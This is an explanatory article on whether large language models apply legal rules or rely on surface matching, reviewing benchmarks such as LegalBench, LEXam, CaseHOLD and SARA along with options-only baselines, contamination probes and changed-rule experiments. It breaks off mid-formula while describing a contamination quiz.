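# Surface Matching or Legal Reasoning: What High Benchmark Scores Show About Large Language Models

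## Surface matching, rule application and what a benchmark score shows

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text to predict which words come next. They now score highly on tests of legal reasoning, but researchers disagree about what those scores show. A model can answer a legal question by rule application, which means checking each condition and exception of the rule against the facts. It can also use surface matching, which means choosing an answer because words or themes in the question resemble familiar material, whether or not the rule supports it. The two methods give the same answer in ordinary cases but different answers in unusual ones, so a high score on a test with few unusual cases does not show which method the model used.

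### The bridge example

Suppose a town posts this rule at a bridge: no vehicle over 3.5 tonnes may cross unless it is carrying a patient. A four-tonne ambulance drives up on its way back to the garage, with no patient inside. May it cross?

The ambulance may not cross, because it weighs four tonnes, which is over the 3.5-tonne limit, and it is not carrying a patient, as the exception requires. In symbols, with w for the weight in tonnes and P for "is carrying a patient", a vehicle may cross exactly when w ≤ 3.5 or P is true. Here w = 4 and P is false. The rule doesn't contain the word "ambulance", but traffic rules often exempt ambulances, and a reader who relied on that association would let the vehicle cross.

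The table below lists variations of the case. The last column shows the answers from using the crude shortcut that ambulances may cross the bridge and other vehicles may not.

| Case | Correct answer | Should the answer change from the original? | Shortcut's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: empty four-tonne ambulance | May not cross | n/a | May cross (wrong) |
| Paraphrase: "an ambulance of 4,000 kg, returning without a patient" | May not cross | No | May cross (wrong) |
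| Added detail: the ambulance is new | May not cross | No | May cross (wrong) |
| Weight changed to 3.2 tonnes | May cross | Yes | May cross (right) |
| Patient on board | May cross | Yes | May cross (right) |
| Rule amended: limit raised to five tonnes | May cross | Yes | May cross (right) |
| Four-tonne bakery van with a patient inside | May cross | Yes | May not cross (wrong) |

The paraphrase and the added detail are invariance tests, which make changes that should leave the answer the same. The new weight, the patient and the higher limit are sensitivity tests, which make changes that should alter the answer. Whether an amendment tests invariance or sensitivity depends on the facts. If the town removed the exception for patients, the answer for the empty ambulance would stay the same, but the ambulance with a patient could no longer cross.

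In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) express the two tests formally for criminal cases. Let x be a case, f(x) the model's answer, and τ(x) the same case after a change τ. If the change is legally irrelevant, f(τ(x)) should equal f(x). If it is material, f(τ(x)) should equal y_τ, the outcome the law requires for the altered case. Changing the defendant's gender, the level of the court or the order in which the facts appear should not affect the verdict. Moving a sum of money across a statutory threshold should change it, and replacing intent with negligence or adding a valid plea of self-defence may also change it.

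Neither the invariance test nor the sensitivity test is enough by itself. The shortcut gives the same answer to the original case and its paraphrase, so it passes the invariance test while being wrong both times. A model that changed its answers at random would do well on a sensitivity test that counted only whether the answer changed. Chen and colleagues use a measure of that sort, change alignment, and pair it with a check on whether the model named the correct statute. Scoring cases in pairs, with credit only when both answers are right, largely solves this problem. The shortcut gets three of the seven bridge answers right when cases are scored individually, but it never gets both the original and a variant right.

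### Reasoning from rules and from earlier cases

American lawyers often describe legal analysis with the acronym IRAC, for issue, rule, application and conclusion. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with an invented company, BusinessMart, which sells most of its goods in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. The issue is where the company has its "principal place of business", which matters for whether a federal court can hear a suit against it. The rule, from the Supreme Court's decision in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, is that the phrase means the place from which a corporation's senior officers direct and control its activities. In the application step, the lawyer connects the rule to the fact that the chief executive and the board work in California. The conclusion is that the company's principal place of business is in California.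 Someone who went by the everyday sense of the phrase might well have said Texas.

To reason from a statute, a law passed by a legislature, a lawyer breaks the text into conditions, asks whether the facts meet each of them, and then looks for exceptions. Under the American test for diversity jurisdiction, for example, a federal court may hear certain disputes only if the opposing parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. People can also disagree about what a condition means. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars, and asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Writers on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, consider an ambulance in such a park. They observe that if the owner asked whether any vehicles had come in, an honest gatekeeper would have to say yes, yet they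 think the rule lets the ambulance enter. That argument doesn't arise with the bridge rule, which states its exception explicitly, and the ambulance in the example is returning to its garage, so nobody can claim an emergency.

A precedent is an earlier court decision that guides later ones, and comparing cases for similarity is a proper part of applying it. Suppose a court has already ruled that a four-tonne minibus crossing the bridge to take a woman in labour to hospital was "carrying a patient". A second minibus then arrives with a man on his way to a routine dental check-up. The similarity between the vehicles is legally irrelevant, because the exception does not refer to the type of vehicle. The lawyer has to ask what made the woman a patient (her condition, its urgency, her destination) and whether the same reason applies to the man. Reasonable lawyers could disagree. Surface matching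 goes wrong here by relying on similarities that are irrelevant to the earlier court's reason. The use of precedent is harder to test than the application of a statute with a numerical limit, because the test-writer must first decide which similarities matter.

### LegalBench

LegalBench is the best-known attempt to test language models on these skills. Guha's group of lawyers and computer scientists assembled 162 tasks from 36 sources and sorted them into six categories. Issue-spotting, rule-recall, rule-application and rule-conclusion follow the steps of IRAC. Interpretation means reading legal texts such as contract clauses, and rhetorical understanding means recognising what a passage of legal argument is doing. About seven in ten tasks test interpretation. Most tasks have a yes-or-no answer, and all have an answer that the designers regard as objectively correct. Each task isolates one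 skill, so a model never has to work through a single set of facts from issue to conclusion, as a law student would in an exam.

The rule-conclusion tasks come closest to the bridge example. In one of them, the prompt explains that the Uniform Commercial Code, a body of American commercial law, governs sales of movable goods, while judge-made common law governs contracts for land and services. The model must then say which applies when Alice sells Bob her bike for $50. Only the outcome counts towards the score. For rule-application, Guha and colleagues reused the same tasks but told the model to explain its answer. A person with legal training then marked whether each explanation was free of errors and whether it contained any analysis. An answer that restates the facts and the rule and then gives the right result is free of errors but contains no analysis. To earn the analysis mark, it must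 also state the inference that a bike is a good.

The two scoring methods gave different results for the 2023 models. GPT-3.5 averaged 78.0 on outcomes, but 58.5 for the correctness of its explanations and 44.2 for analysis. For GPT-4 the figures were 89.9, 82.2 and 79.7. The gap is only suggestive, because the grader read just a sample of the answers on some tasks and most explanations had a limit of 150 tokens (word fragments), which leaves little room to set out an argument.

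Current models score higher, and their scores are close together. On 13 October 2026, the *LegalBench* leaderboard that the testing company Vals AI runs itself had Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56 per cent, Claude Fable 5.1 second with 88.51 and Gemini 4 Argon third with 88.30. Fifty models were within five points of the top score. GPT-3.5 scored 64.37 on the same list and GPT-4 Turbo 80.46, so the large gains came early. Later versions do not always score higher within the leading group. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.57 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 84.60 in its "thinking" mode. The plateau might mean that a core of hard questions remains, or that some of the official answers are open to dispute, but an average score is not enough to tell which.

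A high LegalBench score also does not guarantee a high score on other legal tests. Vals AI's *CaseLaw*, a private test on recent Canadian court decisions, included questions about which of several cases was most relevant as a precedent. Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.03 per cent on LegalBench but 53.05 on CaseLaw, while GPT-4.1 scored 83.10 on LegalBench and 69.88 on CaseLaw. Weak legal reasoning is only one possible explanation for the reversed ranking, because CaseLaw also required models to work through long documents and another language model graded the answers. Vals AI stopped adding new models to CaseLaw after May 2026 because it considered the test saturated. Grok 4.3 led at that point with 79.31 per cent.

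### Why a correct answer fits both accounts

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, that a model can give a legally correct answer while relying on invalid steps. In an example from LegalBench, Sophia, from Nebraska, sues Ava, from Washington, for $34,000. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the federal court had no jurisdiction because the sum was too low. It also wrote that the parties were not diverse because they came from different states, which is the reverse of the rule. A yes-or-no score would have marked this answer correct, but the same mistake would have produced the wrong outcome if Sophia had sued for $100,000.

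The same thing can happen across a whole test. Suppose a test has 100 questions about four-tonne vehicles at the bridge. In 90 of them the vehicle is an ambulance with a patient or a lorry without one. In the other ten it is an empty ambulance or a bakery van with a patient inside. The shortcut from the table scores 90 per cent. So does a model that applies the rule every time but misreads one question in ten, whatever the vehicle. On the ten unusual questions, however, the shortcut is always wrong and the careless rule-applier is usually right, so only those ten help show which method a model is using. The questions may also have been in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination, in which case even the unusual ones no longer show which method it is using.

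GPT-4 answered about 83 per cent of the questions in LegalBench's hearsay task correctly overall, but its accuracy varied widely by question type. Hearsay is a statement made out of court that a party introduces to prove that what it asserts is true. If Kelly said after a crash that Henry had been on his phone, her words are hearsay when her lawyer offers them to prove that he was. They are not hearsay when offered to prove that she was conscious after the crash, because then it matters only that she spoke. Guha and colleagues divided the questions into five types. GPT-4 got 97 per cent right on standard hearsay, but only 45 per cent, worse than chance, on out-of-court statements offered for some purpose other than their truth.

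One would expect that pattern from a model that treats any reported remark as hearsay, but also from one that checks each condition in turn and has trouble with the subtlest, purpose. The result isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because there are only 20 questions of the difficult type, and Guha and colleagues caution that the groups are too small for rigorous statistics. Distinguishing the two would take matched pairs of questions that keep Kelly's sentence fixed and change only the purpose.

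### The objection that the choice is too coarse

The discussion so far has presented surface matching and rule application as alternatives. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) argue that a similar contrast, between memorisation and reasoning, is too coarse for recent models. They describe a broader strategy, pattern-based reasoning, in which a model recognises a new problem as a variant of a familiar template and applies the template's solution. On their account, memorisation is the extreme case, in which the model has already seen that exact problem.

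Their evidence comes from logic puzzles. In the classic one, some children have muddy foreheads, and each child can see every forehead but their own. Their father announces that at least q of them are muddy, then repeatedly asks whether they know if they are muddy. If k children are muddy, those children first know in round k − q + 1. A solver who recognises the puzzle can use that formula without tracking who knows what. The researchers retold the puzzle with new stories, such as one about gymnasts who want to know whether they have reached a final. Separately, they changed its structure so that each participant saw only a random selection of the others. No simple formula covers that version, so the solver must list the possible situations and eliminate those that the answers rule out.

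Using new stories hardly affected the scores. The four models in the main analysis scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on the standard structure and between 0.08 and 0.61 on the altered one, with scores averaged over the "yes" and "no" cases. When the structure was altered, GPT-5 fell from 1.00 to 0.34 on the classic stories and from 1.00 to 0.56 on the new ones. Matching on words cannot explain success with the gymnasts, so the models had evidently picked up something about structure, but it stopped helping once the structure changed.

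The size of the fall should be interpreted cautiously because, as Gabay and colleagues acknowledge, the altered puzzles also require more work. The prompt told models to answer before explaining, which handicaps any model that does no hidden reasoning before it replies. This may partly explain why five of the nine models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, stayed near chance even on the standard puzzle and were excluded from the main analysis.

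The objection applies to the bridge as well. A model might have learned a general template for rules with a numerical limit and one exception, in which it compares the number with the limit and then looks for the exception. It would answer every row of the table correctly, including the one for the bakery van. It might still fail if the town added that the exception for patients does not apply at night, because the template has no place for an exception to an exception. It would be wrong to call such a model a surface matcher, but also wrong to expect it to apply every rule correctly.

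In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) try to define exactly how far pattern matching can reach. They start with fragments of input that have produced the same results in the same contexts in the training data. If "carrying a patient" and "transporting a patient" have always led to the same answer, a learner can swap one for the other in a new case. The "coverage" of a set of training data is every input that such swaps can reach from its examples. In experiments with small models on artificial tasks, accuracy outside coverage stayed at chance, about one in fifty, however long training went on. Inside coverage, the models learned faster when more examples supported a swap. Pattern matching in this sense can therefore handle new cases within a precise boundary. Computing that boundary requires the training data,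 which the developers of the leading commercial models do not publish.

*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) treats the difference between the two as a matter of degree, which depends on how much of the preceding text a model needs to choose its next word. A model that needs only a few recent words can combine short steps it already knows into longer chains, while one that needs nearly all the preceding text is closer to recognising a whole pattern. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve equations and varied how often it restated the current equation. Frequent restatement made the model more accurate, but also more fragile when a random step was inserted into its working. Models that never restated the equation did no better than models trained to answer without any working. Step-by-step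 reasoning can therefore be fragile too, so fragility alone does not prove that a model is matching patterns.

People also make this kind of error, so they are an imperfect standard of comparison. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave everyday problems to 142 people and 46 language models. Nearly everyone recognised that soup on the stove gets warmer when Ali turns the stove on. When the soup was on the table instead, both people and models often failed to say that it gets colder. People averaged 71 per cent, compared with 87 for GPT-5.2 and 90 for DeepSeek-R1. This resembles the empty ambulance case, in which a familiar association overrides a stated fact. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in people too. They also note that a wrong answer does not show that a system lacks the underlying ability, since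 it may have the ability and fail to use it on that occasion. In law the answer is still an error, because the rule forbids the ambulance to cross even if many people would have let it.

### The working definition

Part of the disagreement is about the word "reasoning". In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) finds that the definitions of reasoning in key papers do not fit how language models learn and produce text, and regards the models as statistical pattern matchers with no guarantee of logical consistency. This claim is about the kind of process inside the models and does not predict whether a given model will stop the empty ambulance.

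From here on, "rule application" and "surface matching" describe how a model's answers respond when a case is changed. A model applies a rule, over a stated range of cases, to the extent that it answers sets of related cases correctly. This means its answers change when a decisive fact or the rule itself changes the legal result, and stay the same when only wording or irrelevant detail changes. A model matches on the surface to the extent that its answers follow wording or theme where these suggest a different answer from the rule's. Both are matters of degree, and a model may apply the rule in questions about tax thresholds but match on the surface in questions about hearsay. A model that works from a structural template counts as applying the rule as long as the template fits the cases.

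A system can meet the definition without consciousness or understanding. A one-line spreadsheet formula that compared the weight with the limit and checked for a patient would pass every test in the bridge table. Finding out what produces the behaviour in a language model takes other evidence, such as the working that some models write before they answer or measurements of activity inside the network.

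## Answers that can be guessed or remembered

A model can sometimes pass a legal test without applying any rule. Researchers can often detect this without altering the problems, by checking whether the answer options contain clues, whether one outcome is so common that always choosing it earns a high score, and whether the model may have seen the questions and answers in training.

### Clues in part of the question

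The method comes from research on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first. In 2018, teams led by Adam Poliak and Suchin Gururangan showed that models could often find the answer from the second sentence alone, because its wording gave clues, such as negative words in sentences that contradicted the first. In 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues described a related shortcut: models that saw both sentences tended to accept the second whenever it reused the words of the first. Such a model would infer from "the landlord was sued by the tenant" that the landlord sued the tenant.

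A partial-input baseline is a model's score when it sees only part of the input. In a multiple-choice test, this usually means hiding the question and showing only the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four models this way on three general benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter.

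Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the answer options alone, without the questions. It scored 39 per cent on MMLU, a broad academic test with four options per question, and 41 per cent on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, so guessing would earn only 10 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and they may differ in style from the human-written ones. Without this training, the same model scored 23 per cent on MMLU-Pro with the questions hidden. The trained model's scores therefore show that the options contain clues to the answer, but not that an ordinary model uses those clues when it can also read the question.

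Answering correctly without seeing the question can also take some skill. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options and read samples of their written reasoning. Sometimes the model used a crude rule, such as picking the "messiest" number. At other times it tried to guess the missing question. On school science items, these guesses matched the real question 83 per cent of the time when the final answer was right and 9 per cent when it was wrong.

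### A judges' exam with the questions hidden

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) applied the options-only test to 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for candidates to its appeal courts. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option is "perform various everyday transactions". A reader who knows the Civil Code could recognise the genuine phrase without seeing the question. Given only the options, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose correctly 38.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

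Deleting the questions that one model can answer in this way does not protect a test against a stronger model. Ovcharov showed Haiku each set of options eight times in shuffled order and removed the questions it got right at least five times. On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku scored 20.4 per cent with the question hidden, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3. Ovcharov also tried replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored 16.8 per cent, well below chance, so a model could raise its score by avoiding the option that looks best.

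These scores need correcting for models' tendency to favour certain answer positions. Let p_j be the share of a model's answers that fall on position j, and g_j the share of correct answers at that position. A model that ignored the content of the options would be expected to score the sum of p_j × g_j over the four positions. Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92 per cent of the time, and A was correct for 29 per cent of the questions, so its expected score was 28.7 per cent. Its actual score of 29.2 per cent was above chance but showed almost no use of the options' content. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5 per cent, against an expected 25.0. Of the 18 models that were not used in the filtering, only four exceeded their expected score by more than about three points.

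When GPT-5.6 answers correctly without seeing the question, it may be recognising which option states real law. That takes legal knowledge, so it is more than surface matching, but it is not rule application, because the model has no facts to apply a rule to. With the question visible, GPT-5.6 answered about 96 per cent of a sample of the filtered items correctly, and nobody knows how many of those it could have answered without the question.

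### LEXam and the number of options

The same check gave a different result on *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 7,537 questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. Its multiple-choice questions list several legal statements and ask which are correct, so the options are combinations such as "i and iii", which mean nothing without the statements. When Ovcharov showed the models only the options, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8 per cent on the four-option questions. With the full question, GPT-5.6 scored 80.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.2 per cent.

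Fan and colleagues also took 385 questions, each with five statements, and varied the number of answer options while keeping the statements the same. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of options increased. The last row of the table is a calculation for an imaginary solver, explained below.

| Accuracy, per cent | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
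| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 | 51.6 | 45.2 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4o | 53.7 | 36.4 | 22.6 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6 | 36.1 | 28.9 | 16.0 |
| Imaginary solver | 71 | 56 | 44 | 36 |

Fan and colleagues attribute the fall partly to guessing and to reliance on spurious signals. Partial knowledge could also explain it. Five true-or-false statements have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, so the 32-option version lists all of them and a solver has to judge every statement correctly. With four options, two or three confident judgments are often enough to eliminate the wrong ones.

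The imaginary solver judges each statement correctly 81 per cent of the time, makes its errors independently, and picks the option closest to its judgments. That rate comes from Gemini's score of about 36 per cent with 32 options, since 0.814⁵ is about 0.36. The solver uses no clues in the wording of the options, yet its scores fall almost exactly as Gemini's do when options are added, so the decline is weak evidence of surface matching. The four-option scores do still exaggerate how often models can work out the whole answer. On the main set of 16-option questions, the best models Fan and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored about 52 per cent.

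### Clues in the facts

Clues can also appear in the description of the case. Researchers who train models to predict judgments usually take the facts from the published decision, which a judge wrote after reaching a conclusion. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,158 claims before the UK Employment Tribunal and identified 200 three-word phrases likely to give away the result, such as "respondents failed to". A simple model trained on those phrases alone predicted outcomes better than law PhD students who had read the same case summaries.

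When Watson and colleagues removed the giveaway phrases and retrained the model on the remaining text, its performance hardly changed. They conclude that the texts also contain useful information about the merits. That is plausible, but some giveaways probably remained. A language model had chosen the phrases, and when two legal experts checked a sample of 30, they agreed with each other on only 73 per cent.

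### When one outcome dominates

A model can score well on a test while ignoring the case. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) includes a task in which models classify the outcomes of 273 court documents. The court granted the request in 230 of them, so a program that always answered "granted" would score 84.2 per cent. The best model, Nemotron Super 3, scored 96.0 per cent, and only the 11.8-point difference shows any skill.

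Many researchers therefore report macro F1, which gives every outcome equal weight. For each outcome, precision P is the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that are correct, and recall R is the share of cases with that outcome that the model predicts correctly. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), and macro F1 is the average F1 over all outcomes. The program that always answers "granted" has a precision of 0.842 and a recall of 1 for that outcome, which gives an F1 of 0.91. It scores zero on the other three outcomes, so its macro F1 is 0.23. In *RTI-Bench* (2026), a test on Indian freedom-of-information appeals, Mistral 7B had an accuracy of 57.3 per cent but a macro F1 of 37.0, because it did badly on the rarer outcomes.

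Another remedy is to balance the test. In *LegalBench-BR*, Carvalho Neto (2026) asked models to sort Brazilian appeals into five areas of law. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 94.5 per cent on a set in which 78 per cent of the cases were civil, but 65.7 per cent on a set with equal numbers from each area. It labelled 38 per cent of the cases in the balanced set as civil, but only 20 per cent were.

Carvalho Neto attributes the whole drop to the loss of the majority shortcut, which can't be quite right. Haiku recognised 81 per cent of the civil cases in the balanced set. At that rate, it could have scored at most about 85 per cent on the original set, where 78 per cent of the cases were civil, even if it got all the others right. The cases may have differed in difficulty, or the balanced sample, with only 21 cases per area, may have been unrepresentative. Haiku had also drafted the dataset's labels,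 so its mistakes may have entered the answer key.

### Testing for memory with CaseHOLD

Court opinions are public, so models have probably seen many of them in training. This is a problem for *CaseHOLD*, a test built from American opinions. When judges cite an earlier case, they often add its holding, the legal rule it established or applied, in brackets. CaseHOLD removes the holding and offers five candidates, the original and four similarly worded holdings from other citations. A model that had memorised the opinion could simply recall the missing holding.

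Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, tested eight models on all 5,314 questions in the test set. GPT-4o did best, with a macro F1 of 0.744. To check for memorisation, Arvin told GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each passage with invented case names, courts, years and page numbers but preserve the legal discussion. "Harmon v. OKI Sys." became "Taylor v. XYZ Corp.", for example. The typical rewrite changed about a tenth of the text. Macro F1 fell only to 0.728, and 88 per cent of the answers stayed the same.

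Arvin takes this as some assurance that the scores do not come from memorised case law, but calls it inconclusive. About nine-tenths of each passage stayed the same, as did the wording of the correct holding, so a model could still have recognised either. The experiment is better evidence against the narrower possibility that models recall the answer from the name of the case.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, repeated the test on 406 passages with ten models, most of them much newer. Replacing the real names and citations with invented ones lowered their accuracy by between 0.5 and 5.7 percentage points. Demir also gave the models only the five options and the citation of the earlier case. Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose the right holding 74.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. It had evidently memorised many of the cases, yet its accuracy fell only 3.2 points,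 from 88.7 to 85.5 per cent, when the names were invented, which suggests that the passage alone was usually enough to find the answer.

The models may still have answered without checking whether the passage supported the holding. In one of Arvin's examples, about searches at sea, the words "Coast Guard" and "vessel" point to the answer, and changing names would not remove them. Demir therefore replaced the correct holding in 1,670 questions with a similar one from another case and added "none of these" as a sixth option. The six models that answer by generating text still picked a holding in 38 to 86 per cent of these questions. They used their lowest reasoning settings, so more reasoning might have helped, but the result is what one would expect if they often choose the closest match. Researchers have made the same kind of substitution in medical tests.

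### Knowing the law and remembering the test

A model can legitimately use a citation to recall what the court decided, as a lawyer would, and that legal knowledge would also help with a new brief that cites the same case. Remembering the later opinion from which CaseHOLD took the passage helps only with that test question, because the opinion contains the missing words. In the bridge example, a model may rely on its memory of the town's rule, but not on a memorized answer to the question about the empty ambulance.

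Ovcharov tested separately for memory of the exam itself. Examiners invent the wrong options, so a model cannot derive their exact wording from the law. When one wrong option was hidden, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6 per cent of 406 questions, and GPT-5.4 in 6.4 per cent. Both had probably seen some of the exam, which has been public since July 2024. They were no better at guessing the answers to those questions from the options alone than they were on the other questions, so memory of the exam probably does not explain their high scores when given only the options. But the margins of error are wide enough to allow an advantage of more than ten points.

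A probe that finds no memorisation does not prove that a test is clean, because each probe detects only some forms of it. In 2024, Balepur and colleagues replaced all four options with the correct answer and asked for its original letter, which a model could know only from having seen the item. The models did little better than chance, but a model that had learned the answers with the options in a different order would have failed too. A model may also refuse to recite text it has seen, as GPT-4o did for 81 per cent of Ovcharov's requests. Contamination quizzes, which researchers have also used on tax cases, may also miss memorisation.

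Suppose half of all public tests had leaked into training data, and a probe caught 40 per cent of the leaks with no false alarms. Of every 100 tests, 80 would pass the probe and 30 of those would have leaked, so a test that passed would still have a 37.5 per cent chance of having leaked. The real rates are unknown without access to the training data. LEXam's exams, too, came from a public website. Fan and colleagues shuffled the statements into new combinations, so a memorised answer letter would not help, but a model could still have memorised which statements were true.

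## Experiments that change the rule

A probe for memorised questions can miss them, but a researcher can keep the familiar facts and state a new rule in the prompt that makes the memorised answer wrong. For example, if the town raised the bridge's limit to five tonnes, a model that had memorised the answer about the empty ambulance would still answer that it could not cross.

The change has to reverse the answer, so raising the limit to only 3.8 tonnes would not be enough. The new rule should also be about as hard to apply as the old one, because otherwise a lower score may reflect only the added difficulty. The prompt must specify that its rule overrides real law. Without that instruction, a model that answers from real law may have misunderstood the task.

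### Common, rare and invented state rules

American states often answer the same legal question differently. *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember* (Doyle and Tucker, 2026) used these differences to vary how familiar a rule is likely to be to a model. A majority rule, which most states follow, should appear often in training data. A minority rule, which few states follow, should appear less often, and a hypothetical rule, which no state follows, hardly at all. The rules covered damages, hearsay and noncompete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor after they leave. Each area had 8 to 12 fact patterns, written so that the choice of rule changed the outcome. The prompt gave the model one of the rules and the facts, and told it to act as a legal expert answering an exam question.

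For example, suppose an engineer promises not to join a rival firm in the same city for six months after leaving a job, then joins one the next day. Most states enforce such promises if they are reasonable, so a court in one of those states would probably hold the engineer to it. California enforces almost none of them. An invented rule might make them enforceable only against employees with at least seven years' service, and the answer would then depend on how long the engineer had worked for the original employer.

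Doyle and Tucker found that models did best on majority rules, less well on hypothetical rules and worst on minority rules. If familiarity alone determined accuracy, models would have done better on minority rules than on hypothetical ones. Doyle and Tucker suggest that a common rule may interfere with an uncommon one that contradicts it.

If contradiction alone determined that order, the hypothetical rule would still come last, because it also contradicts the majority rule and lacks even the minority rule's modest presence in the training data. The majority rule must therefore interfere more with the minority rule than with an invented one. That is plausible because judges and textbook writers usually discuss the majority rule alongside a minority rule, but not alongside a rule invented for an experiment. So a model may have learned to associate the wording of the majority or minority rule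 with the results of the other.

Another possible explanation for the order is that minority rules have more conditions or are harder to state clearly. With 8 to 12 fact patterns in an area, a single answer changes the score by roughly 8 to 12 points. The order alone also doesn't show how often the models applied the uncommon rules correctly. A follow-up could give all three rules the same number of conditions and use many more cases. Doyle and Tucker recommend hypothetical rules for future tests because such rules resist contamination and law schools already use them to examine students.

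*CrossLex* (2026) extends the idea from states to countries. It covers 55 legal issues that arise in China, California and Germany, and some of its wrong options apply another jurisdiction's rule. A model that knows a common answer but ignores where the case arises will tend to choose one of these wrong options.

### SARA and the invented statutes

The most detailed experiments with changed rules use American tax law. For *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020), Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme simplified nine sections of the federal tax code and wrote 376 short cases about them. The dataset is called SARA (Statutory Reasoning Assessment). In 276 cases, the solver must decide whether a claim follows from the statute and the facts or contradicts them. Under one provision, people who are legally separated under a court decree do not count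 as married. If Alice and Bob married in 2012 and separated under a decree in 2017, the claim that this provision applies to Alice in 2012 is false.

In the other 100 cases, the task is to calculate how much tax someone owes. In one bracket, the tax is $3,315 plus 28 per cent of taxable income above $22,100, so someone with a taxable income of $30,000 owes $3,315 + 0.28 × $7,900 = $5,527. If the rate rose to 30 per cent, the tax would be $5,685. The arithmetic is easy, but a solver first has to work out the person's marital status, dependants and deductions from other sections.

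Holzenberger and colleagues also translated the statute and the cases by hand into Prolog, a programming language in which a program derives conclusions from formally written rules and facts. Such a program is called a symbolic solver. For example, a sentence saying that Alice and Bob married on a certain date becomes a list of facts: there is a marriage, Alice is a party to it, Bob is a party to it, and it began on that date. The program answered every case correctly, but someone has to translate the text first, and a small mistake in the translation can ruin the result.

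In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) tested GPT-3 on 100 of the true-or-false cases. Its best score was 71, with the relevant section in the prompt. Without the section, the same prompt produced a score of 38, below the 50 expected from guessing. GPT-3 recognised eight of the nine sections from their text alone, so its training data evidently included the real statute. The researchers knew of no way to tell how much its imperfect memory of the statute affected the score, so they wrote new statutes out of nonsense words.

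In one of these, a "rolang" is any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse". Subsection (b) defines a soultratessly as any "oxideney" or "chastiles", and subsection (c) defines a parkinse as any "portle" or "frestes". Alexis is a portle, so subsection (c) applies to her and subsection (b) does not. When asked whether (b) applied, GPT-3 went through all three definitions and then concluded that it did.

On statutes of this size, GPT-3 was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did equally badly when the definitions appeared as ordinary numbered sentences, so the statutes' layout was not causing the errors. In 2,204 of its 2,272 wrong answers, it said that a provision applied when it did not.

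Two worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's score on the simplest statutes to 100 per cent. When each term had three alternatives and the definitions ran three layers deep, the score with examples was 81 per cent. One of the two examples always had the answer "no", which may explain much of the improvement, since nearly all of GPT-3's errors were incorrect "yes" answers. GPT-3 could evidently follow the simplest statutes, but often failed to do so without examples.

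Nonsense words prevent a model's memory from helping or interfering. Changing a number in a real statute keeps the interference, so it better tests whether a model will follow a rule that conflicts with what it has learned.

### A quiz for memorised tax cases

SARA has been online since 2020 and is part of LegalBench, so it could easily have entered the training data of newer models. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) first tried to measure how much of SARA these models had memorised. They adapted a method from Golchin and Surdeanu's *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023) that doesn't require access to the training data.

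In the quiz, a model must pick which of several versions of a SARA case has the dataset's exact wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the false versions by swapping ordinary words for synonyms. In the first round, all four versions are false and the right answer is a fifth option, "none". This round shows which positions the model tends to avoid when it guesses. In the second round, the researchers put the genuine text in one of those positions, so a habit of choosing A, for instance, cannot produce a high score.

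They then correct the result for guessing with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

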